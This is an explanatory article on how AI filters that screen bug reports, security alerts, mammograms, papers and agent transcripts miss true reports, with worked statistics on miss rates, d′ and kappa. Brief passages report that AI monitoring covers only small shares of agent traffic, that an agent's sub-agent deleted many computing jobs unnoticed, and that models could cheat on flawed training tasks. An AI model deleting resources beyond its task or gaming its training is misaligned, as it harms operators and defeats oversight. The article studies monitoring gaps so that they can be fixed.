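# False negatives when AI filters reports before human review

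## How a filter before human review works and how its misses are counted

Many organisations receive more reports than their staff can read. A software company gets bug reports from outside researchers, a security team gets alerts from its detection software, a hospital gets mammograms, and an AI developer accumulates transcripts of what its agents did on its computers. Most of this material needs no action, but a small part is very important. People used to sort it with some help from fixed rules. Increasingly, an AI model reads it first, and people see only what the model passes on.

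A model that decides which reports reach human reviewers is a filter. A true report describes something real that the reviewers are there to find, such as a working exploit or a tumour. A miss, or false negative, is a true report that the filter discards. Misses are harder to notice than false alarms. A reviewer who opens a worthless report soon recognises it, but nobody reads a discarded one, so a miss may be discovered only when someone exploits the flaw or the patient falls ill.

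### From arrival to appeal

HackerOne runs programmes in which companies invite outside researchers to look for security flaws in their products. Its guide *How Hai Triage Works* describes how the researchers' reports are filtered. When a report arrives, an AI agent reviews it, typically within 5 to 15 minutes, and assesses whether it is likely to be valid. The agent can then send the report straight to the human validation team or leave it to a human intake analyst. It can also act on its own, by asking for more information or by closing the report as a duplicate, spam, merely informative or not applicable. The intake analyst sees the agent's assessment next to the text and either closes the report or forwards it to the validation team, which can still close it. According to Lee (2026), in *Navigating the AI Wave*, a researcher who disagrees with an automatic closure can return the report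 to a person by commenting on it. Lee puts the agents' share of HackerOne's total volume at close to 50%.

A filter scores each report on how likely it is to be true and discards those that score below a cut-off. Neither the score nor the cut-off has to be a visible number. HackerOne's agent acts alone when it has "sufficient information and confidence", which implies a cut-off without specifying it. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review about software testing, used the language model Claude Opus 4.8 to sort 2,245 records by title and abstract. Its rule that uncertain records stay in is a low cut-off expressed in words.

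Appeals work only when the sender notices the closure and cares enough to argue, as a researcher hoping for a bounty does. Security alerts come from programs, and nobody submits a transcript of an AI agent's work hoping for a reply, so wrongly closed alerts and transcripts will usually stay closed.

### Discarding, delaying and lighter review

Filters handle low-scoring reports in different ways. Some discard them, while others move them down the queue so that people read the most urgent reports first and the rest later. A filter can also reduce the number of reviewers, for example by sending a mammogram to one radiologist instead of the usual two. Organisations combine these designs. HackerOne, for example, both closes reports and routes the most critical ones to the front of the queue. Of these designs, only discarding prevents anyone from reviewing a report.

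A system that ranks reports for human review can in effect discard some of them if reviewers don't reach the end of the queue. In February 2023, a user reported a Facebook post three times. Meta, Facebook's owner, ranks such reports by signals that include how widely the post is spreading and how severe the suspected violation is, and it automatically closes any report that nobody reviews within 48 hours. Nobody reviewed any of the three reports in time. The user appealed to the Oversight Board, which examines Meta's moderation decisions. After the Board selected the case, Meta determined that the post did break its rules on bullying.

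A backlog can leave reports unreviewed even when no AI filters them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology keeps the national database of known software vulnerabilities, and its staff add details such as severity scores to the entries. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and a backlog that began in early 2024 never cleared. In April 2026, NIST (2026) announced that it would move all backlogged entries published before March 2026 into a category named "Not Scheduled". The entries remain public, and vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be exploiting had always had priority, so the loss is milder than a deletion. But an ordinary entry in that category now waits until someone emails to request attention for it, which leaves it in roughly the same position as a closed bug report.

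### Four ways to lose a true report

An organisation can miss a true report because the filter never scans it, scores it below the cut-off, or flags it without the flag reaching anyone, or because a person reads it and wrongly dismisses it. These failures need different fixes, and a filter's published error rate usually covers only the reports that scored too low.

Scanning depends on coverage, the share of incoming material that the filter examines. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs monitors (filters that read the transcripts of AI agents and pass on those that look concerning) over its own internal traffic. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's report, states that the monitors examine all of the output in one category of agent traffic, 25% of the consequential actions in another, 0.2% of a third and 0.02% of the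 rest. About 50 transcripts a week reach human researchers. Even a perfect monitor that examined a random 0.2% of exchanges would miss 499 of every 500 concerning ones. rud.is also describes an incident in which an employee whose AI use fell outside the monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task. One of the sub-agents it started deleted a large number of computing jobs, and staff learned of it from the missing jobs.

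A report that the filter does scan can still score too low, and the reasons may be mundane. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, studied the first sorting of alerts in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's network for intrusions. They gave a language model 1,247 alerts, one at a time, along with tools to search the surrounding logs, and had it close or escalate each alert under five different ways of organising its reasoning. When the searches returned no records, four of the five approaches closed at least 88% of the alerts that came from real attacks. The model tended to treat an empty search as a sign that nothing was wrong, although it may only have searched in the wrong place.

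The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a large-scale failure of delivery that was also partly a case of missing scans. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off the classifiers that block help with biological weapons on the platforms where outside contractors rate the models' answers. The same setting switched off logging, so nothing went to review. When Anthropic later ran another model over the stored conversations, it flagged 1,197 transcripts. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is only partly reassuring, because a second AI filter chose what the staff read, and that filter has its own miss rate.

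Human reviewers also miss true reports. Reinforcement learning trains a model on many automatically scored practice tasks, and Anthropic uses monitors to find tasks that a model can cheat on. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed tasks in training for too long. The monitors failed to flag other flawed tasks. In spring 2026, problems were arriving faster than the company could filter or fix them, so there was a backlog here too.

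### The four outcomes and the rates

For the part of this that belongs to the filter, every scanned report ends in one of four cells.

| | Passed to a person | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| True report | true positive (TP) | false negative, or miss (FN) |
| False report | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of all true reports that the filter passes on, TP / (TP + FN). The miss rate is the share of all true reports that it discards, FN / (TP + FN), so it equals one minus sensitivity. The false omission rate is the share of discarded reports that were true, FN / (FN + TN), and one minus this rate is the share of discarded reports that were false. Prevalence is the share of incoming reports that are true, (TP + FN) divided by the total.

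The two denominators cause most of the confusion in this subject. Suppose two organisations each receive 10,000 reports, and each one's filter closes 5,000 of them. In the first organisation, 2,500 of the 10,000 reports are true, and the filter closes 250 of those. In the second, only 200 are true, and the filter closes 60 of those.

| | 2,500 true reports | 200 true reports |
|---|---|---|
| True, passed on | 2,250 | 140 |
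| True, discarded (misses) | 250 | 60 |
| False, passed on | 2,750 | 4,860 |
| False, discarded | 4,750 | 4,940 |
| Prevalence | 25% | 2% |
| Share of closures that were right | 95% | 98.8% |
| False omission rate | 5% | 1.2% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 30% |

The filter with the higher share of correct closures loses three times as large a share of the true reports. Its 98.8% is only slightly better than chance. Closing half of the 10,000 reports at random would lose about 100 of the 200 true ones, yet 98% of closures would still be correct because 98% of all the reports are false. When true reports are rare, nearly all closures should be expected to be correct, so that figure gives very little idea of how many true reports are lost.

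The miss rate equals the false omission rate times the share of reports that the filter discards, divided by prevalence. For the organisation with 200 true reports, that is 1.2% × 50% ÷ 2%, or 30%. When prevalence is low, even a tiny error rate among discarded reports can mean that the filter misses a large share of the true ones.

Sensitivity does not change with prevalence in this way because, as the statistics software maker MedCalc explains, it is calculated only from the cases that are truly positive. The share of correct closures does change, and NCSS's *Binary Diagnostic Tests* gives the formula, an application of Bayes' theorem, for adjusting it to a known prevalence. The first organisation's filter passes on 90% of true reports and discards about 63% of false ones. If it were installed where only 2% of reports are true, its share of correct closures would rise from 95% to 99.7% without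 any improvement in the filter.

The alert experiment shows the same gap in measured data. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from an attack. The best of the five approaches missed 40.4% of these, yet the figures that Tsegai and colleagues report imply that about 92% of its closures were right. They then built a system in which one agent challenges the proposed decision and another judges the dispute. It requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. That system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, and about 99.3% of its closures were right. The miss rate fell by 37 percentage points, while the accuracy of closures rose by about seven. These rates count alerts, and a missed alert is not necessarily a missed attack. Two detection rules that fired repeatedly during a single recorded campaign produced 220 of the 225 alerts, so an analyst who received some of them might well have found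 the rest.

Published false negative figures do not always use the denominator a reader would expect. *False Negative Rate*, a reference chapter on diagnostic tests, defines the rate as the complement of sensitivity, so misses are divided by true cases only. *RARE* (2026), which describes a method for building tests of document search systems, reports "only 4.2% false negatives" for a language model that weeds out flawed items. The model accepted 20 flawed items, and the 4.2% comes from dividing these misses by all 480 items that people checked, including sound ones. Dividing by the flawed items gives miss rates of 10.4% and 16.4% for the two stages of filtering. The rates in ordinary use probably differ from these too, because the sample held equal numbers of items that the model had accepted and rejected. If the first stage normally accepts nine items in ten, and its error rates among accepted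 and rejected items stay the same, it misses about half of the flawed ones.

All of these calculations need the number of misses, which daily operation does not supply. An organisation can count the reports its filter discards and, after human review, the passed reports that were true. To estimate how many true reports are in the discard pile (everything the filter closed without human review), someone has to read part of it. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, people screened everything the model had kept and a sample of what it had excluded, and found one miss, for a recall of 99.1%. Because that miss came from a sample, the whole pile probably contains more than one, and the true recall is likely to be a little lower.

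Counting a filter's misses also requires a reference verdict, the judgement treated as the truth. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine sets of screening decisions, some by people and some by language models, against 316 papers that had turned out to be eligible. Seven of those papers each appeared in only one set, always one made by people. Without the human workflows, those seven would have been missing from the list of eligible papers, and every language model's recall would have appeared higher.

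## How the score and the cut-off determine the miss rate

A filter's miss rate depends on how well its scores separate true reports from false ones and where the cut-off lies. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for electronic signals and psychologists soon applied to people, measures the two separately. In *A decision-making theory of visual detection* (1954), Tanner and Swets analysed how an observer detects a light against an evenly lit background. When the light is faint, the evidence on some trials with a light is weaker than on some trials without one, so the observer must decide how much evidence is enough for a "yes". A companion paper, *The human use of information* (1954), reported two experiments in which observers tended towards the choices that maximise expected gain. David Green and John Swets wrote the standard textbook in 1966.

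*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) applied the theory to practical yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person has HIV or an aircraft wing is cracked. In its simplified example, normal eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and eyes with glaucoma have pressures from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A doctor who treats readings of 30 or more as positive will miss some people with glaucoma and wrongly flag some without it. Any other cut-off in the overlap also produces both errors, in different proportions.

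### Two curves and a cut-off

The simplest version of the model gives true and false reports bell-shaped (normal) distributions of scores with the same spread. Measure scores in standard deviations and put the average false report at 0. The average true report then sits at d′ ("d-prime"), the separation. The filter passes every report that scores above the cut-off k. Write Φ(x) for the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point x standard deviations above its average, so that Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(2) is 97.7%. Then:

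- sensitivity = Φ(d′ − k)
- miss rate = Φ(k − d′)
- share of false reports passed = Φ(−k)

If a filter has a d′ of 2, a cut-off halfway between the two averages, at k = 1, misses 16% of true reports and passes 16% of false ones. Lowering the cut-off to 0 reduces the misses to 2.3% but passes half of the false reports. Moving the cut-off always trades one error for the other. Reducing both at once requires a larger d′, which means a better model or better information for it to use.

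If we know the shares of true and false reports that a filter passes, we can rearrange the formulas to estimate d′ as Φ⁻¹(sensitivity) − Φ⁻¹(share of false reports passed), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. In the earlier example of two organisations, d′ is about 1.6 for the filter that received 2,500 true reports and about 0.5 for the one that received 200.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the share of false reports passed, for every possible cut-off. It runs from the corner where the filter discards everything to the corner where it passes everything, and it is higher in between when the scores separate true and false reports better. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen true report scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When true and false reports have equal spreads of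 scores, the AUC equals Φ(d′/√2), because the difference between the two randomly chosen scores has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2.

Swets and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with mammograms. Lowering the cut-off from a 5% to a 2% probability of cancer raises the share of cancers found from 80% to 95%, and the share of healthy women falsely flagged from 20% to 50%. Swets and colleagues don't say whether these two results lie on the same curve, but the results very nearly do, since d′ in the equal-spread model is 1.68 at the 5% cut-off and 1.64 at the 2% cut-off.

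### The price of a 1% miss rate

To miss only 1% of true reports, a filter needs a cut-off 2.33 standard deviations below the average score of true reports. It then passes a share Φ(2.33 − d′) of the false reports to human reviewers. The table gives this share at three miss rates.

| Separation (d′) | AUC | False reports passed, 10% missed | False reports passed, 5% missed | False reports passed, 1% missed |
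|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 61% | 74% | 91% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 24% | 36% | 63% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 4% | 9% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 5% |

A filter with an AUC of 0.92, or a d′ of 2, can spare its reviewers only 37% of the false reports if it may miss no more than 1% of the true ones. If an organisation has 10,000 reports, 200 of them true, its reviewers would have to read about 6,350 reports to catch 198 of the true ones at a d′ of 2, about 2,650 at a d′ of 3 and about 660 at a d′ of 4. Stricter targets quickly add to the reading, even with an excellent filter. At a d′ of 4, cutting the miss rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the share of false reports passed to reviewers from 5% to 18%.

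### Equal accuracy, different misses

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, has the same weakness as the share of correct closures when true reports are rare. Godhwani and Benrimoh (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER*, had language models screen 7,741 abstracts for a review of research on psychosis. Human reviewers had ultimately included 71 of the papers, so excluding every paper would have been 99.1% accurate. Gemini Flash was 98.6% accurate but found 15 of the 71, while Grok-4-fast, with a prompt that favoured inclusion, was 75.0% accurate and found 60.

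The published rates give a d′ of about 1.7 for both models. With only 71 true cases, either estimate could be off by a few tenths, but the rates don't suggest that Gemini Flash was worse at telling relevant papers from irrelevant ones. The main difference was that Gemini Flash had a much higher cut-off for including a paper.

Balanced accuracy averages a filter's accuracy on true reports and its accuracy on false ones. It remains useful when true reports are rare, but it does not show where the cut-off is. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how models decide whether a request calls for a software tool. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had similar balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely called the tool, even where it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

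The AUC does not determine the miss rate either, because it describes the whole curve and a filter operates at one point on it. Curves with the same AUC can have different shapes. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) tests detectors that look for malicious inputs in a language model's internal activity, with various short texts added to the input. On a Llama model, a text that names malicious intent and a content-free "A/B" text give AUCs of 0.936 and 0.934. When the cut-off is set so that only 1% of harmless inputs trigger the detector, the text about intent catches about 28 percentage points more of the malicious inputs than the content-free text, which does worse than adding no text. A filter that must miss very little operates at the other end of the curve, where few false reports are discarded, and the AUC can mislead there in the same way.

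### Wide spreads and unusual true reports

The table assumes that scores for true and false reports are equally spread. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested the equal-spread assumption on three small models that answered factual questions, using the probability a model gave its own answer as the score. Scores for right answers were more spread out than scores for wrong answers in every condition. The ratio of the narrower spread to the wider one, estimated from the slope of the ROC curve on transformed axes, ranged from 0.52 to 0.84. When the spreads are unequal, the standard replacement for d′ is dₐ = √(2/(1 + s²)) × (Φ⁻¹(sensitivity) − s × Φ⁻¹(share of false reports passed)), where s is the spread of scores for false reports divided by the spread of scores for true reports. When s is 1, dₐ equals d′.

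The difference matters most for low miss rates, because a wide distribution of true reports has a long lower tail. If s is 0.6 and the AUC is 0.983, the same as for a d′ of 3 with equal spreads, missing only 1% of true reports requires passing 40% of the false ones, compared with 25% with equal spreads. Trivia questions are very different from bug reports or transcripts, so an organisation would have to measure the ratio for its own filter.

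A few true reports that look nothing like the rest can do more damage. A filter might have a d′ of 4 for 98% of true reports but score the other 2%, which describe a new kind of problem, exactly as it scores false reports. Its AUC would be 0.988, slightly better than that of an ordinary filter with a d′ of 3. But to miss only 1% of true reports, it would have to pass half of all false reports, while the ordinary filter would pass a quarter. An organisation that had never seen the new kind would probably assume a d′ of 4 for all true reports and set the cut-off to miss 1% of them. It would then miss about 95% of the new kind, though only about 2.9% of true reports overall.

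### How language models produce scores

An operator can get a probability from a language model by asking it to state one, by reading one from the model's internal output, or by asking the same question several times and counting the votes. For filtering, the most important property of any such score is that it ranks true reports above false ones. This is different from calibration, which means that about 20% of the reports scored at 20% are true, and likewise for other scores. A filter that gave every report the prevalence as its score would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because it would rank all reports equally. Calibration matters when an organisation treats the score as a literal probability, for example by discarding everything "below 5%" without checking how often past reports with such scores were true.

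The main advantage of **stated confidence** is that it works with any model. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each and had them state how likely their answers were to be right. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367. Stronger models have come out since, and larger models in the same generation were consistently better calibrated, so the best current ones may well do better. But the cheap models that an organisation might prefer for reading thousands of reports scored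 poorly.

Stated probabilities also tend to cluster around a few values. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's were close to 25% or between 80% and 100%. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites evidence that small models, when simply asked for a percentage, report nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. If most reports share the same few scores, only a few cut-offs give meaningfully different results, and moving the cut-off slightly may change nothing or discard thousands more reports.

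The score also depends on what the model's confidence refers to. A model that is 90% sure a report is false has given it a score of 10%, not 90%. Godhwani and Benrimoh asked for confidence in the verdict, and they report very poor calibration, with a Brier score of 0.82 for one version of Gemini Flash that was 92.6% accurate. If that version's confidence had been given as 100% for every verdict, its Brier score would have been about 0.07. The most likely explanation is that the calculation treated confidence in an exclusion as confidence in an inclusion, so these figures are weak evidence about the models' calibration.

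**Token probabilities** give finer scores. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every candidate, so an operator can compare the probability of "yes" with that of "no". Many commercial models do not expose these probabilities, which also depend heavily on the surrounding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept answers from five open models fixed and measured each answer's probability after different prompts. After a bare question, the probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUC of 0.57, barely better than chance. After the prompt that had originally produced the answers, the AUC was 0.76 and the average probability rose from 0.15 to 0.73. Stated confidence, with an AUC of 0.70, fell between the two.

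The first token may not contain the verdict. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) studied models that choose the better of two responses. Three Qwen3 models began with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. In those cases, forcing a verdict from the first token mostly selected whichever response came first.

Typed decision models, a newer kind of product, return only a probability for each permitted answer. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested eight of them as judges of paired answers. The models cost a small fraction as much as ordinary language models and gave more consistent verdicts. But rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, and good calibration did not prevent this. If the same weakness carries over to filtering,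 an angry but correct bug report could score well below a calm one.

**Repeated votes** turn yes/no verdicts into a score. Suppose a model says "yes" to a true report 30% of the time. A single verdict misses the report 70% of the time, but passing any report that gets at least one "yes" in five votes reduces the miss rate to 17%. Extra votes don't help if the model says "no" every time. Votes can also be badly calibrated. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) combines the most common answer with the average confidence stated by the runs that gave it. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 17.6 percentage points on familiar kinds of question and 30.5 on unfamiliar ones. Additional training reduced these to 9.7 and 18.2. The larger error on unfamiliar questions matters for filters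 because new kinds of true report are often the most valuable.

### The cut-off inside a yes/no verdict

Many filters just ask the model whether a report is worth a person's time. These filters still have a cut-off, but nobody has chosen it explicitly. Swets and colleagues criticized this in the statistical software of their day, which sometimes gave only a verdict based on an "often unexplained decision threshold". In a language model, the wording of the prompt largely determines that threshold.

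Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured how instructions change the cut-off and the separation (d′) for refusals. They gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under different standing instructions and counted a refusal as a "yes, this is unsafe". Every model refused more readily under instructions that stressed refusing than under instructions that stressed answering. Separation changed much less, and inconsistently. At the average d′ of about 2.4, the measured shift in cut-off toward answering would raise the share of unsafe requests that get through from about 19% to 26% and lower the share of safe requests refused from 7% to 4%. More explicit rules also made the models more likely to refuse without reliably improving d′. The three most advanced models were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each, so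 the evidence comes mainly from smaller open models.

The paper-screening experiment shows a much larger shift. With the original criteria, grok-4-fast found 31 of the 71 relevant papers and passed 159 irrelevant ones. After Godhwani and Benrimoh reorganised the criteria and biased them towards inclusion, the same model found 60 and passed 1,896 irrelevant ones. The miss rate fell from 56% to 15%, while d′ went from about 1.9 to 1.7, well within the uncertainty. All of the gain in sensitivity apparently came from a lower cut-off.

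Overall accuracy can stay nearly constant while the kind of error changes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models check answers to difficult questions against the known solutions, using 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and rarely changed much, though this figure overstates the judges' accuracy because most of the verdicts treated as correct were those the judges themselves had reached almost unanimously. But the share of errors in which a judge accepted a wrong answer fell by 28.9 percentage points with detailed prompts, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points.

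Replacing the model can move the cut-off even if the prompt stays the same. Dong and colleagues found that one release of Mistral-Small-24B was too reluctant to act and another was too ready. They also reversed the question for 16 models, asking whether using a tool would be a mistake instead of whether it would be wise. Four models were reluctant mainly because they were biased towards the word "No". A filter built on one of those four would discard more reports if the prompt asked "Is this report valid?" than if it asked "Can this report be closed?"

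Stating the share of true reports in the prompt also moves the cut-off, by an amount that is hard to predict. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether German texts came from a person or an AI and stated different base rates in the prompt. Models with only initial training adjusted their answers less than the stated rates warranted, while most models further trained as assistants adjusted them too much. An assistant model used as a filter and told that only 2% of reports are true might therefore discard far too many.

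Asking for a score instead of a verdict lets the organisation set the cut-off itself. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) describes a tool for screening research papers that lets users adjust a cut-off on the probability the model states. Its prompt also contains the instruction "when in doubt, include". The score can be much more informative than the verdict. In Laubrock's pilot work, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other commercial models each identified at most 16% of AI-written chat messages as AI-written with any of five prompts. But Opus's confidence ratings ranked the messages with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90, so a lower cut-off would have recovered many of the misses. GPT-5.4-mini, the smallest of the four, had an AUC between 0.20 and 0.34. It tended to rate human messages as more AI-like than the AI-written ones, so lowering its cut-off would have passed mostly human messages first.

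## Reviewer disagreement and what counts as a wrong discard

The reference verdict usually comes from a human reviewer, and a second reviewer would have decided some cases differently. One reviewer may therefore count a discarded report as a miss while another considers it correctly closed.

### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, has twice tested how much its verdicts depend on who gives them. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, look back at the first test, which they ran as programme chairs in 2014. They randomly chose 170 of the 1,678 submitted papers, split the reviewers into two groups and had a committee from each group judge every chosen paper independently. Four papers dropped out along the way. These were the verdicts on the other 166:

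| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

The committees agreed on 123 papers, a percentage agreement of 74.1%, and disagreed on 43, or 25.9%. Much of the agreement is unremarkable, because both committees rejected about three papers in four. Two committees that drew lots at the same acceptance rates would both have accepted 6.9% of the papers and both rejected 54.5%, so they would have agreed on 61.3% by luck. Cohen's kappa measures how far reviewers get from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

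κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For the 2014 experiment, κ = (0.741 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613) = 0.33.

Researchers were most surprised that each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Committee 2 rejected 21 of the 43 papers that Committee 1 accepted, and Committee 1 rejected 22 of the 44 that Committee 2 accepted. With so few accepted papers, the true share rejected could be anywhere from just under 40% to just over 60%.

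Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe how the conference repeated the experiment in 2021, when it had more than five times as many submissions. This time 882 papers went to two committees, which did not know about the experiment. They disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%, which gives a kappa of 0.34. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%, and of the papers that one rejected, the other accepted 14.9%. These figures count 118 papers that were withdrawn by their authors after the first reviews as agreed rejections. Excluding them raises disagreement to 26.6% and lowers kappa to 0.31, but probably makes the committees look a little too inconsistent, since authors tend to withdraw papers with bad reviews.

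If one committee had been the filter and the other's decisions had been the reference, the filter would have been 77% accurate and missed about half of the true reports. It would be odd to call all of those misses mistakes, because when the 2021 chairs asked the people in charge of the split papers what had happened, 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline. In other cases one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had overlooked, but a miss rate counts both kinds of split the same way.

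Agreement on rare problems was much worse. In 2021 one committee flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Each committee left out more than 85% of the papers the other flagged. If all 882 papers were eligible, the committees agreed on about 96% of them, but the kappa was 0.11.

### Mammograms and harmful AI responses

Radiologists seem to agree far more often, but mostly about women whom neither would recall. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, analysed the mammograms of 401,682 women in the English screening programme between 2012 and 2014. Two readers independently decided whether to recall each woman for further tests. They agreed on 93.6% of women at a first screen and 97.2% at later ones. But at first screens, the second reader would not have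 recalled 3,076 (37%) of the 8,255 women whom the first reader recalled, and at later screens the share was 39%. Overall agreement was still higher at later screens because readers recalled fewer women and agreed about nearly all the rest.

Kappa was about 0.62 in both groups. Quinn and colleagues argue that kappa is unsuitable for screening because it is distorted when recalls are rare. Kappa does fall when one category is rare. A filter that passes 90% of true reports and discards 90% of false ones has a kappa of 0.80 when half of all reports are true and 0.24 when 2% are, although its miss rate is 10% in both cases. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests whether AI models follow their developers' written rules, attributes the low kappas among its human raters to the same effect, because most responses complied with the rules.

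Quinn and colleagues recommend the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa as one alternative, and it rose from 0.87 at first screens to 0.94 at later ones. But for yes-or-no verdicts this measure is twice the percentage agreement minus one, so it is just as uninformative about rare true reports. The table of verdicts itself is more useful for studying misses.

The measured rate of false negatives can depend heavily on which reviewer's labels are treated as correct. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, had two people read 1,050 responses from seven language models and decide whether each response complied with a malicious request. They agreed on 92.6% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.66, but one person labelled 161 responses harmful and the other 103. These figures imply that both labelled the same 93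 responses harmful. The second person therefore missed 42% of the harmful responses if the first person's labels are the reference, and the first missed 10% if the second person's are.

An AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, rated the same responses. Its agreement figures imply that it missed 14% of the responses the first person called harmful and 9% of those the second did. Both rates are correct. They differ because the second person had a higher threshold for calling a response harmful, and responses that meet a higher threshold are usually easier to catch.

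Labels for AI agents vary in reliability too. In *DelegationBench* (2026), three people judged whether an agent should go ahead in each of 156 scenarios or stop, for example to ask the user first. Pairs of them agreed on 74% to 80% of scenarios, with kappas between 0.47 and 0.60. The three annotators of *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), who labelled individual steps of agents that operate a computer, agreed much more often. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, was 0.84. It may have helped that uninformative steps, such as clicks on empty parts of the screen, had already been removed. But the question was probably also easier, because whether a click serves the user's task is more definite than whether an agent should have asked permission.

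### The miss rates that one agreement figure allows

Companies often report how frequently a filter agrees with human reviewers. The software company Elastic, for example, reports 85%. If a filter agrees with its reference verdicts on 85% of reports, and 25% of reports are true, its miss rate (the share of true reports it discards) could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. It is 0% if all the disagreements are false reports that the filter passed, and 60% if they are all true reports that it discarded, since it would then have missed 15 of every 25.

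We can calculate the miss rate if we also know what share of reports the filter passes. The share of all reports that are misses is (disagreement + prevalence − share passed) / 2, and dividing this by prevalence gives the miss rate. The table applies this calculation to three filters that each have 85% agreement, with 25% of reports true.

| Share of reports passed | True reports discarded, as share of all reports | Miss rate | Kappa |
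|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 0% | 0.67 |
| 25% | 7.5% | 30% | 0.60 |
| 10% | 15% | 60% | 0.50 |

Kappa falls as the filter gets stricter, but a kappa of 0.50 alone gives little indication that the filter is discarding three in five true reports.

The upper limit on the miss rate is (1 − agreement) / prevalence, or 100% if that is smaller. When only 2% of reports are true, a filter could have an agreement of 85%, or even 98%, and still miss every true report. Agreement would have to reach 99.8% to guarantee a miss rate of at most 10%. The mammogram readers did not agree with each other that often, so a filter could hardly be expected to agree with either of them that often.

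### Errors in the reference verdict

A reference verdict can also be plainly wrong. If reviewers label false reports as true, a good filter will discard most of them, and each discard will count as a miss. Suppose 200 of 10,000 reports are true, and a filter discards 5% of the true reports and 95% of the false ones. It misses 10 true reports. If the reviewers mislabel just 1% of the 9,800 false reports as true, the filter will discard about 93 of those 98, and its measured miss rate will be about 35% instead of 5%.

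The Kentucky Cancer Registry must find the reports of cancer among the pathology reports that laboratories send it. Hands, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification*, trained a filter for the registry and tested it on about 418,000 held-out reports. The filter discarded 478 of the 154,580 reports that the existing labels marked as reportable, an apparent miss rate of 0.3%. Hands and colleagues then reread 30 of the 478, chosen at random, and found nothing reportable in 26, some of which contained an explicit finding of no malignancy. The other four were real misses, all involving rare conditions.

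If those 30 are typical, only about 64 of the 478 were real misses, though with such a small sample the number could be anywhere from 20 to 150. Hands and colleagues did the rereading themselves, knew that they were looking at apparent misses and describe the exercise as "not rigorous". A more careful check supports them. Two specialists independently read 600 reports, half of them labelled reportable, and a third settled the disagreements. They overturned 62 of the 300 reportable labels. Some overturned labels are to be expected, because the specialist who assigns the original labels works fast and is supposed to keep anything that might be a cancer. Correcting both the number of misses and the number of true reports lowers the miss rate among reports labelled reportable from 0.3% to about 0.05%.

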